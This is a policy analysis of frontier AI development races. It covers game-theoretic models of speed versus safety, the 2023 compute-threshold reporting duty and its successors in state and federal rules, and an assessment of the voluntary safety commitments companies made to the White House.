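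Developers as a group prefer safety when p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33 percent here. Safe behaviour spreads by imitation only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent. Sanctions help when p is between these two limits. The upper limit rises with more than two developers, because at least one of them is more likely to cut corners and win. When the prize is a long way off, steady earnings matter more than speed, and safe behaviour usually prevails. Han and colleagues think some risk-taking may even need encouragement in that case.

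In a follow-up, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) modelled the sanctions themselves. Safe developers could slow down unsafe ones, for example by reporting them to the authorities or refusing to work with them, but doing so also slowed their own development. These sanctions reduced unsafe behaviour in the middle range of risk, even when they slowed the punisher considerably. Very effective punishment also suppressed fast development where the risk was low and speed was more beneficial than precautions. Rewards for safe developers avoided that side effect but usually did less to reduce unsafe behaviour. The researchers therefore prefer rewards while the risk is unknown and sanctions once it is clearly high.

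The word "innovation", which they use for the low-risk range, can mislead because the models leave out harm to anyone outside the race. Social welfare is the developers' average payoff, and the setback falls on the developer that took the risk or, in a variant, on all the racers. This fits a company that ships an unreliable product and loses its customers, but not a catastrophe, since a 30 percent chance of disaster would count as acceptable in the example above. If outsiders bear most of the harm, sanctions start to help at a risk much lower than 33 percent.

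### The price of a month's delay

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how large a reduction in danger a lab would require to slow down by one month. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends 5 percent of its compute on safety research and chooses how to split the rest between capability research and customers. Faster capability research ends the period sooner but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up.

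Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1.39 corresponds to 75 percent. V is the amount by which H falls if every lab finishes one month later, so a V of 1 percent means that H falls by 0.01. The other symbols are:

- N, the number of labs.
- r, the monthly discount rate, here 0.25 percent. A payoff loses that much of its value if it comes a month later.
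- κ (kappa), the reward for being early. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. Gan uses 0.075, so a year's lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5.
- π, the commercial prize as a share of everything the labs stand to gain. If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a business worth B and the winner also gets a prize Π, so π = Π/(Π + NB). With three labs and a prize three times as large as B, π is 0.5.

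If one of three equally advanced labs delayed finishing by a month, it would lose 0.25 percent of its expected payoff because everything would arrive later. Its chance of winning the prize would also fall by a twentieth, from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent. The prize makes up half of its expected payoff, so this would reduce that payoff by another 2.5 percent, for a total loss of 2.75 percent.

What it gets in return is less danger. If all three labs waited, H would fall by V, but when only one waits H falls by V/3. The other two labs benefit from that reduction as well, but the lab that slows down counts only its own payoff. It accepts the delay if V/3 is more than 2.75 percent, or in other words if V is more than about 8.3 percent. For any number of labs, the condition is

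V > Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three labs, the right-hand side is 0.25 + 0.50 + 7.5. The 0.25 is ordinary discounting, the 0.50 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, and the 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize.

If a common rule holds every lab to the same limit, all the labs wait together. No lab's odds get worse and the full reduction V counts, so the condition becomes V > r, or 0.25 percent. Without the rule, a racing lab that starts from a 75 percent chance of catastrophe would do its part in a month of industry-wide delay only if the delay lowered that chance to about 73 percent. Under the rule, a fall of less than a tenth of a percentage point would be enough.

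The hurdle is also higher with four labs than with two. With two labs, the prize is 3/5 of the total and the hurdle is 0.50 + 7.5 × 1 × 3/5 = 5.0 percent. With four, the hurdle is 1.00 + 7.5 × 3 × 3/7, or about 10.6 percent.

| Case | Hurdle for a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule, three labs | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
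| Two labs racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule in the table would nearly halt capability research for several years, and no government has come close to proposing that. Gan also calculates the best rule that delays the end of the takeoff period by no more than 12 months, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent.

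### Safety work and restraint by a single lab

Most rules and promises on frontier AI call for more safety work but let each company set its own pace of development. Gan models the effect of forcing every lab to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it falls to 4.1 percent.

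Part of the shortfall comes from how the labs in the model respond. When safety work makes each step less dangerous, a lab has less reason to hold back, so the labs raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of compute, the most the safety requirement allows. In a related exercise, where each month of safety research produces more knowledge, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the benefit. Diminishing returns explain another part of the shortfall, since five times as much compute for safety makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast. Gan applies the result to the White House Accord of September 2026, under which companies accept safety audits but no limit on speed.

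If one of the three labs alone cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, the level under the common rule, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This is 27 percent of the reduction under the common rule. One lab is a third of this industry, so its restraint still helps, and its rivals do not undo it. The danger stays high because the other two labs are still racing.

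In the model, a lab that slowed down alone would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would drop from 33 percent to about 1 percent. A joint promise to slow down would not hold, because each lab would gain by breaking it while the others kept it.

Other economists are more hopeful about one company slowing down first. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, reports that in this model a company that credibly commits to moving more cautiously leads its competitors to slow down as well. In Gan's model, rivals slow down a little if the prize is large compared with the rest of the business and speed up if it is small. Neither paper has data on how a real competitor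 reacted, so it is still unclear whether rivals would slow down or speed up.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

The figures of 75 percent and 18 months come from a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used as a worked example. Gan did not measure the reward for being early either, but set κ to the value that makes three labs choose to spend half their compute on capability research. Discounting and the uncounted danger explain only 0.75 percentage points of the 8.3 percent, so the contest has to account for the remaining 7.5. The model therefore shows how strong the prize would have to be if labs do race at that speed in those conditions, but it cannot be evidence that they race because of the prize.

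The danger also cannot be correctly divided between the contest and the labs' failure to count all the danger they add, because the two causes multiply each other. If only the contest is removed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the way to the common rule's 6 percent. If the labs first start counting all the danger they add while still competing, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the total fall.

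Lower estimates of the danger weaken the result further. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the hurdle for racing labs is 1.7 percent a month, about seven times the common rule's hurdle instead of 33 times. Below roughly 12 percent, no value of κ fits, because discounting and the uncounted danger already push labs past the assumed speed. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent, according to Gan, though those estimates are not for a full-speed takeoff.

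Some of the model's simplifications probably matter as much as its inputs. Safety effort is fixed unless Gan changes it by hand. The model also ignores revenue from customers during the takeoff period, has each lab choose its research share only once, and assumes the danger ends when the period ends. The comparison between the two hurdles holds despite these simplifications. As long as there is more than one lab and arriving early helps to win something, a lab deciding alone demands more safety in return for a month's delay than the labs would demand together, though how much more is unknown.

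### Slowing down without a law

In Gan's model, the labs cannot respond to a rival's restraint by slowing down themselves, because none of them can change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that watch each other and can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, which is slower than the companies' top speed of 1. Disaster can strike only while the leading company is ahead of safety knowledge. The companies can race at speed 1 or pace themselves by staying level with safety knowledge and moving at speed g. A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

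In the simplest case, the risk of disaster has a constant rate λ whenever the leader is ahead of safety. If both companies race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If λ is lower than this, both do better by racing, and lasting restraint is impossible. A company whose rival races regardless gives up more by slowing down, (1 − g)α, because it also loses ground. It gains from slowing down, at least for a while, only if λ is above this higher number.

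With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1.0. A risk of 0.9 lies between them, so either racing or pacing can last. Both companies would be better off pacing, but if each expects the other to race, each races. Knowing that breaking away would set off a race can keep them at the slower speed. In this range, a government might be able to slow development without large penalties by getting each company to expect restraint from the other.

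Pacing only works if companies can see what their rivals are building. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between when a company builds a model and when its rival finds out. During that time, a company can race in secret and build a lead it keeps even after the rival responds. If the risk is in the middle range and never rises above its upper limit, pacing holds only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside the companies could shorten the delay.

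A disclosure rule could therefore slow a race without mentioning speed, provided that rivals learn what it reveals. By the same reasoning, a rule that delays the release of finished models and keeps them secret in the meantime could make restraint harder. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite effect of information because, in their model, a team that learns about a close rival can respond only by taking more risks, whereas here it can reward the rival's restraint with its own. Real developers can do both. In Gan's variant, all labs publish their capability findings immediately, so none can get ahead and they slow down to the coordinated pace. However, real publication comes late, leaves things out and reaches foreign competitors too.

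Trust matters as well as visibility. In their earlier paper, Fudenberg and Koh consider companies that suspect their rival will not stop under any circumstances. If the suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can do harm, because each company prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop.

### The number of competitors

If competition causes developers to rush, having fewer competitors might seem safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts resources from safety to speed and raises the risk. Beyond a certain number of companies, all of them keep racing even though the winner's expected value from building the technology is negative.

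A made-up example shows how it can be rational for a company to build a technology it considers dangerous. Suppose winning is worth 100 to a company, a catastrophe is worth −200 to it whoever causes it, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent if anyone builds the technology. Building it is then worth 60 − 80 = −20 to a company that is certain to win. If a rival is going to build it anyway, a company that stays out expects −80, while one that joins in with an even chance of winning expects 30 − 80 = −50. The company therefore joins, although both would prefer that nobody built the technology. UChicago Harris points out that companies in this position have a selfish reason to ask for rules that bind them all. A chief executive who warns about the technology, builds it and calls for regulation is therefore not necessarily a hypocrite.

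Researchers agree less on whether going from five competitors to three helps. Polborn (2025), one of the same three economists, had earlier found the reverse in a different model, where the danger appears as soon as there are two competitors and additional ones make them less reckless. In that model, the most reckless competitor alone determines which levels of risk can last. Gan's result also changes if each additional lab brings its own danger instead of sharing a fixed total. The part of the hurdle due to the contest then peaks at three labs and declines, although the total danger still grows in the cases Gan calculated. The models' results are much more consistent for the step from one developer to two, but the industry was well past that in 2023.

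Limits on resources also have uncertain effects on safety. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each company more resources always brings the technology sooner. When there are few companies, it can also lower the risk, because each company can use some of the extra resources for safety. A cap on compute could therefore make a small group of developers both slower and less careful.

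### Which measures of 2022 and 2023 touched speed

For these models, the important questions about a rule are whether it limits how fast developers advance and whether it applies to all of them. Few of the measures in place or agreed by the end of 2023 limited developers' speed, and none limited it for all of them.

| Kind of measure | Effect on the speed of development | Did it hold all competitors to the same limit? |
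|---|---|---|
| Guidance and principles (NIST framework, British white paper) | None; the white paper came with public money for more computing | No limit |
| Company promises and plans for government testing (White House, Bletchley) | None on training; tests could delay a release | No limit; each company decided how long to test |
| G7 code of conduct | One sentence against developing systems with substantial risks, without a threshold | No; voluntary |
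| Reporting duty in Biden's order | None directly; a company could report a training run and carry on | The same duty to report, but no limit |
| EU AI Act, as agreed | None directly on training; duties could delay a release in Europe | The same duties for models on the European market, but no common pace |
| Chinese rules on generative AI | None on research; security assessments could delay a public launch | Only for services to the public in mainland China |
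| American chip export controls | Yes, by making computing power scarcer and more expensive | No; they targeted China |

A delayed release postpones revenue, which may slow a developer down if it needs that money for its next model. But the developer can train the next model while testers examine the current one, so pre-release testing delays products much more than it slows the research behind them.

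The chip controls are the exception. They slowed some competitors to keep others ahead, whereas a common rule would apply to all of them. If the controls removed a serious rival from the race, the hurdle for waiting in Gan's formula would be slightly lower for the remaining labs. However, American developers could still buy as many chips as before, and they had no assurance under any American rule that the others would wait.

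The reporting duty in Biden's order may have had an indirect effect, because someone outside the company could learn of a very large training run before the model was on sale. Mutual restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model requires this kind of information. But the reports went to the Commerce Department, not to rival developers.

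## Reporting duties triggered by training compute

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the only binding American duty of that year that depended on the size of a training run. It directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on their largest models, starting at the planning stage. The order led to one mandatory survey and a draft regulation before President Trump revoked it in January 2025. By then, no company had released a model known to exceed the main threshold.

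### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a potential dual-use foundation model. Commerce was supposed to decide which models and computing clusters counted. Until it did, the order set the thresholds at 10²⁶ operations for a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster. A cluster of that speed needs roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at the precision common in training. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as genomes, the threshold was 10²³ operations.

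A company above the model threshold had to report its current and planned training and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights and how it secured them. It had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous, and describe what it had done in response. Anyone with a large enough cluster had to report its location and total computing power, even if they weren't training a model on it.

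NIST was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and models copying themselves. The order did not require them to run those tests. This gave companies a small incentive not to test for dangerous capabilities, because a company that hadn't tested had no bad results to disclose. But reporting no tests might have drawn unwelcome questions from officials, so the net effect could have gone either way.

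A president generally needs a statute to impose duties on companies, and Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. Its Section 705 lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The maximum penalty for wilfully refusing is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but its executives are unlikely to risk a criminal conviction to avoid reporting.

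### From the survey to the revocation

Commerce sent its survey in January 2024 to companies it had identified as building or planning such models. The draft regulation, published in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024, would have replaced this one-off survey with quarterly reporting. A company would have had to e-mail the Bureau of Industry and Security each quarter if it planned to cross a threshold within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer, with seven days for any follow-up. After reporting, the company would have had to confirm each quarter that it had nothing new to report, until it had done so seven quarters in a row.

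The draft covered the foreign branches of American companies, so a developer could not avoid reporting just by training at an overseas branch. It was less clear about training in stages. Its definition of training included later steps such as fine-tuning, but the threshold applied to "any AI model training run", and the draft did not say whether a company had to add up the compute from several runs on the same model.

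The reporting duty rested on a defence statute, so Commerce had to justify it in terms of defence. It argued that arms makers would need frontier models, so the government had to know who was building them and whether they were reliable and secure. One stated use of the reports was to decide whether the government should stimulate the models' development. Officials could therefore have used information collected under the order's heading "Ensuring Safe and Reliable AI" to speed development up.

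The department never finalized the draft. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 through an order titled *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### The cost of compliance

Commerce estimated that the quarterly rule would take 5,000 hours of work a year across all the companies it covered, and that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. The department did not estimate what those hours would cost. At an assumed $150 an hour for a mix of engineers and lawyers, they would cost $750,000 a year, or $50,000 per company if split among 15.

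Training costs far more than reporting. The research group Epoch AI cites comments from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and estimates that the training took 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations. If the cost was $30 million, a run of 10²⁶ operations at the same price per operation would cost about $88 million, and a year of reporting would add about 0.06 percent. Even if one company did all 5,000 hours of work at $500 an hour, it would spend $2.5 million, less than 3 percent of the cost of the run.

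Developers may have worried more about leaks and what officials might do with their answers than about staff time. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) reviews the public comments on the draft. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI objected to mandatory reporting as such. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of four times, more time to answer, and secure handling of its answers. OpenAI wanted the bureau to collect only standardised information relevant to national security, and to use it only to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available.

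### Did the duty constrain anyone?

When Commerce published the draft, it noted that the model threshold exceeded the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use". The first model above 10²⁶ in the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, a few weeks after the revocation.

The duty did have something to apply to. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train. A cluster exactly at the order's threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would need 53 days for that, and the end of February was only 39 days after the revocation. xAI therefore started the run while Biden's order was still in force, unless its cluster was much faster than the threshold. If the quarterly rule had existed in 2024, xAI would have had to report its plan to train Grok-3, and probably the cluster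 as well.

The duty could directly change only what developers disclosed to the government, and that change may have been small. The leading developers had already promised to share some safety information voluntarily. Bullock responds that a voluntary promise lets a company choose what to share and when, whereas the draft rule let officials choose the questions, including questions on topics it did not list. That difference is real, but the survey answers are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies disclosed anything they would otherwise have withheld. There is no public evidence that a developer trained a smaller model, postponed a run or spent more on safety because of the duty, and any of these would be surprising given that the duty cost only about $50,000 a year.

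### Training just below the threshold

In *Beyond FLOPs*, the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn warn that developers might train models only up to a compute threshold to avoid regulation. Such models could be more prone to errors and bias than fully trained ones, in which case the rule would add to the harm it was meant to prevent. They give no example of a company doing this.

Economists find this kind of avoidance in tax data, where reported incomes cluster just below the point at which a higher rate begins. Similar avoidance of the reporting duty would produce a cluster of models trained with slightly under 10²⁶ operations and a gap just above that threshold. A cluster caused by the duty should appear after October 2023, fade after January 2025 and be absent among Chinese developers, which did not have to report.

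Epoch AI's list of large models, which runs to mid-2025, does not show models clustered just below the reporting threshold. The highest estimate below the threshold is 6.4 × 10²⁵, for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Most 2024 models with an estimate are between 1 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁵. A developer training the largest model it could without reporting would have used at least twice the compute at the top of that range.

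These estimates are too rough to rule out avoidance. When a company publishes no figures, Epoch AI often infers compute from benchmark scores, and in its own checks this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of up to that size, GPT-4.5's training compute could be anywhere from 2.9 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶, on either side of the threshold. The list has no estimate for several important models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3.

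The largest models passed 10²⁶ later than the growth in training compute would have predicted. This looks a little like avoidance, but the time needed to build bigger clusters and the commercial appeal of models that are cheap to run are more likely explanations. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grew by a factor of 4.6 a year and that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ in March 2023. At that rate, the largest models would have passed 10²⁶ in the spring of 2024, almost a year before Grok-3. But developers that wanted to stay under the threshold had no reason to stop at 4 × 10²⁵, and Grok-3 itself was roughly where the trend predicted.

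The cluster threshold also made keeping training runs small less useful as a way to avoid reporting. A company with enough chips to exceed 10²⁶ operations in a couple of weeks had to report those chips even if all its models were small. Evidence that a developer still limited a training run to avoid reporting would have to come from internal plans that reduced the run's size after the order was issued, or from records of how many chips the developer used and for how long.

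### Information, expertise and a borrowed number

Bullock supports the duty largely because of what officials would learn from it. Most proposals for stricter regulation require a government to collect and understand safety information, which takes practice. Quarterly reports would have given the bureau that practice before it had to make harder decisions. The argument is reasonable, but the benefit depended on the reports continuing for years, and the bureau got only one survey from the order.

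Biden's order had a more durable effect as a template for later bills. It presented its threshold of 10²⁶ operations as a stopgap until the Commerce Department chose something better, but California's legislature used the same figure in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, and then in SB 53. New York used it too and kept the order's wording, "integer or floating-point operations". *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that a draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, also uses it.

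### The objection to using an emergency law

Critics of the order, including prominent Republicans, argued that the Defense Production Act did not authorise the duty. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, told the bureau that the act is an emergency statute and that the government should not use it in peacetime for purposes unrelated to defence production. President George H. W. Bush raised a similar concern when he renewed the act in 1992, complaining that peacetime surveys of industry would intrude on the people who own and work in American businesses.

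Bullock thinks the objection is fair as policy but weak as law. Section 705 is broadly worded, and Congress has stretched the act's definition of national defence to include critical infrastructure and homeland security. Presidents of both parties have used the act for other purposes, such as supplying California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis. The bureau had surveyed the AI industry once before, in 1994. Indefinite reporting was new, but Bullock finds nothing in the act against it.

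No court settled the question. A lawsuit would probably have had to come from a developer covered by the rule, and none seemed interested in suing. Bullock expected the duty to last unless the next administration dropped it, which it did. The order's main weakness was that a later president could revoke it without a vote in Congress. In the autumn of 2024, a developer deciding whether to reorganise its testing around quarterly reports therefore had to consider that the duty might be gone in a few months.

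### Compute as a measure of danger

The more lasting objection is to the threshold itself, because models trained with about the same compute can differ in ability, as Chinchilla and Gopher did. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point to designs that reduce computation by using only part of the model for each input. They also point to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one and gets much of the stronger model's ability with a fraction of the compute. De Mooy adds that further training after the main run, such as fine-tuning or teaching a model to reason step by step, can take little compute and change what the model can do without pushing it over a threshold.

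As training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold protects less every year. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. A dangerous capability that required 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would then require about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, and a developer could build it without having to report it.

The threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional. In 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one), and more than 200 by 2030. Officials can raise the threshold to keep the number of covered models small, as Biden's order allowed, but then even more of the compute-efficient models would fall below it.

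The harm done when a compute threshold catches a harmless model depends on what the threshold triggers. A report takes only some staff time, but a licensing process that lasts months is expensive and gives developers a much stronger incentive to stay below the threshold. De Mooy calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk". Developers know a model's training compute in advance, so it is a defensible trigger for a reporting duty that takes little work, but it is a poor basis for deciding which models are safe. Under either requirement, the threshold can still miss a small but capable model. The order partly addressed this problem by setting a much lower threshold for biological data.

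### Thresholds after the revocation

State laws have kept the compute threshold, while the federal government has moved to a test of capability.

| Measure | Trigger | What follows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Run above 10²⁶ operations, or cluster above 10²⁰ per second, including plans | Confidential reports to the Commerce Department | Revoked January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Model above 10²⁶ operations; more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Public safety documents and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
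| New York's RAISE Act | The same thresholds | Similar duties | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified test of cyber capabilities | Voluntary government access before release | Framework finalised by August 2026 but not public in September |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law applies to developers that "trained or initiated the training" of a model above the compute threshold. The total includes compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A model distilled from a stronger one can still fall below the threshold, because the compute used to train the stronger model does not count. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it called the threshold "an acceptable starting point" but noted that some powerful models might fall below it. California's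 Department of Technology must review the definition by 1 January 2027.

New York's legislature had tried to close the distillation gap. Its original RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing costs, as well as models distilled from them. An amendment in 2026 replaced this with California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also made revenue the test for the heavier duties. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train one of the largest models and have only the lighter duties. Companies that only build products on someone else's model have none of these duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency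 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Neither state requires developers to disclose planned training runs or the locations of their clusters. Biden's order would have given officials months of warning, whereas the state laws mostly require documents about models that already exist.

Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. It does not mention compute. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*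 reported in September that the standards were still confidential.

A capability test can catch an efficient or distilled model that a compute threshold would miss, at least if its developer takes part. It is also hard for developers to aim just below a secret cut-off. But a developer can ask officials about a model only once there is something to test, after spending much of the money. The benchmark also covers cyber capabilities but not biological weapons or loss of control. De Mooy proposes combining the two approaches. Developers would know from a public compute or capability threshold whether to expect a review, and the review would use classified tests. American export controls on encryption worked similarly for decades, with the government publishing the key lengths that mattered but keeping its assessment methods secret.

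## Voluntary commitments to governments

Under Trump's June 2026 order, developers choose whether to let officials test a model before its release. American policy on frontier models has relied on this kind of voluntary cooperation since July 2023, when seven companies made eight promises to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. There was no penalty for breaking the promises, so any effect they had must have come through weaker pressures, such as embarrassment or fear of legislation.

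### The eight promises of 2023

| Promise | What the companies undertook to do |
|---|---|
| Testing | Have staff and outside experts probe models before release for risks such as help with weapons or cyberattacks |
| Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards |
| Security of weights | Protect unreleased weights against hackers and disloyal staff |
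| Reports of flaws | Encourage outsiders to find weaknesses, for example by paying bounties |
| Watermarking | Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images |
| Public reporting | Publish each model's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses |
| Research | Study risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy |
| Beneficial uses | Build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change |

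The White House did not specify how much testing was enough or what result should stop a release. Some of the promises also served the companies' own interests. A developer that has spent $100 million on a training run already has reason to protect the weights from theft and advertise its model's abilities. It has less reason to publish the model's weaknesses or tell a competitor how users got around its safeguards.

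### Pressure without a penalty

Journalists, customers and employees can hold a company to a public promise. This works best when a broken promise is easy to see. Outsiders soon notice if a company fails to publish a promised report, but they may never learn that it neglected its internal security unless there is a theft.

Fear of a law was a plausible motive for companies to sign voluntary commitments in 2023. The White House (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action" and said in the same statement that it was preparing an executive order and would pursue legislation. A company that expects a law can gain from making promises early, because legislators may then decide a strict law is unnecessary or may base one on what the signers already do. This incentive fades once the company stops expecting a law.

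The companies also signed in groups, so each could hope that its rivals would bear similar costs. The July commitments included a promise to set up or join a forum for sharing safety information, and within days of signing, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. But a rival's promise gives a company little reassurance if the company expects the rival to break it.

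### A pledge that depends on the rival

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) added pledges to the race model in which two developers choose between safe and fast work. Before the race, each developer can pledge to work safely, but the pledge takes effect only if both make it. If one refuses, the other works fast as well. A developer that pledges and then cheats faces punishment from its rival or an outside institution, while one that openly refuses to pledge faces no sanction.

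In the earlier example with a 60 percent chance of a setback, a developer that worked fast against a safe rival earned 1.2. With pledges, a developer that refuses to pledge earns only 0.6, because its rival stops taking precautions too, while one that pledges and keeps its word earns 1. A developer can now earn 1.2 only by pledging and cheating, so to deter this the punishment has to lower the cheat's payoff by more than 0.2. In one case the researchers examine, punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the honest developer's from 1 to 0.7, so the honest developer reaches the prize first.

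If the chance of a setback is only 20 percent, two fast developers earn more than two safe ones, so both refuse the pledge and work fast. A government therefore doesn't need to know how risky the technology is, because the developers' choices already depend on the risk. This is the researchers' main argument for pledges over general sanctions. But like their earlier models, this one leaves out harm to outsiders. If a setback would hurt millions of other people, letting developers refuse the pledge is no longer harmless.

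The White House promises did not meet the model's conditions very well. Each company's promises applied whether or not its rivals kept theirs, and xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers made none. Nobody was responsible for detecting violations, and the promises included no penalties.

### Broken promises as deception

American consumer protection law comes close to the sanction in Han's model, because it can punish a company that breaks a promise but not one that promised nothing. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. The commission considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, and the commission doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead them. A developer that advertises that outsiders test every model before release, and then skips the testing, could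 break this law even though no statute requires the testing.

For a first offence, the Federal Trade Commission usually obtains an order against repeating the deception, and it seeks large fines when a company violates the order. Facebook settled charges in 2011 that it had broken its privacy promises to users, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. A developer that breaks a safety promise for the first time is therefore more likely to face years of supervision than an immediate fine.

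Many of the 2023 promises would also be hard to use in a deception case. For example, the companies committed "generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, and a failure to do that is difficult to prove. The commission would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, and few customers choose a chatbot because its weights are secure. A company can also withdraw a promise openly before it acts differently, as Anthropic did with part of its safety framework in February 2026. The commission began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI under its consumer protection powers that summer, but no court has decided whether breaking a promise to the White House is deception.

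This kind of enforcement also discourages clear promises, because a company's lawyers have good reason to prefer "we take security seriously" to a list of measures that an investigator could check.

### What sixteen companies could show

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published by Wang, Huang and colleagues in 2025, is the most thorough check of the promises. The researchers turned each of 30 short passages from the text into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models or had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point if its publications up to 31 December 2024 contained enough evidence for a yes. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports, and where a question concerned a particular model, they used the company's flagship.

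Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 76 percent. All four then discussed the disagreements. People answering at random would agree about half the time, so the scores involve a good deal of judgement. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the promises.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

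| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 16 companies | 53% |
| Seven signers of July 2023 | 69% |
| Eight signers of September 2023 | 45% |
| Six members of the Frontier Model Forum | 74% |
| Ten companies outside the forum | 41% |

Early signers scored higher, but probably not because they signed early. Both the July and the September signers had more than 15 months to publish something, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the July signers' existing business better. Inflection's result supports this explanation. Inflection was the only July signer outside the Frontier Model Forum, and it scored 37 percent, less than the average September signer. It had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024. A company's size and closeness to the frontier seem to explain its score better than when it signed.

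Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, got no points, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) each got two out of three. Only Anthropic gave evidence of a programme against insider threats. Companies also scored poorly on reporting of flaws by outsiders, at 34 percent.

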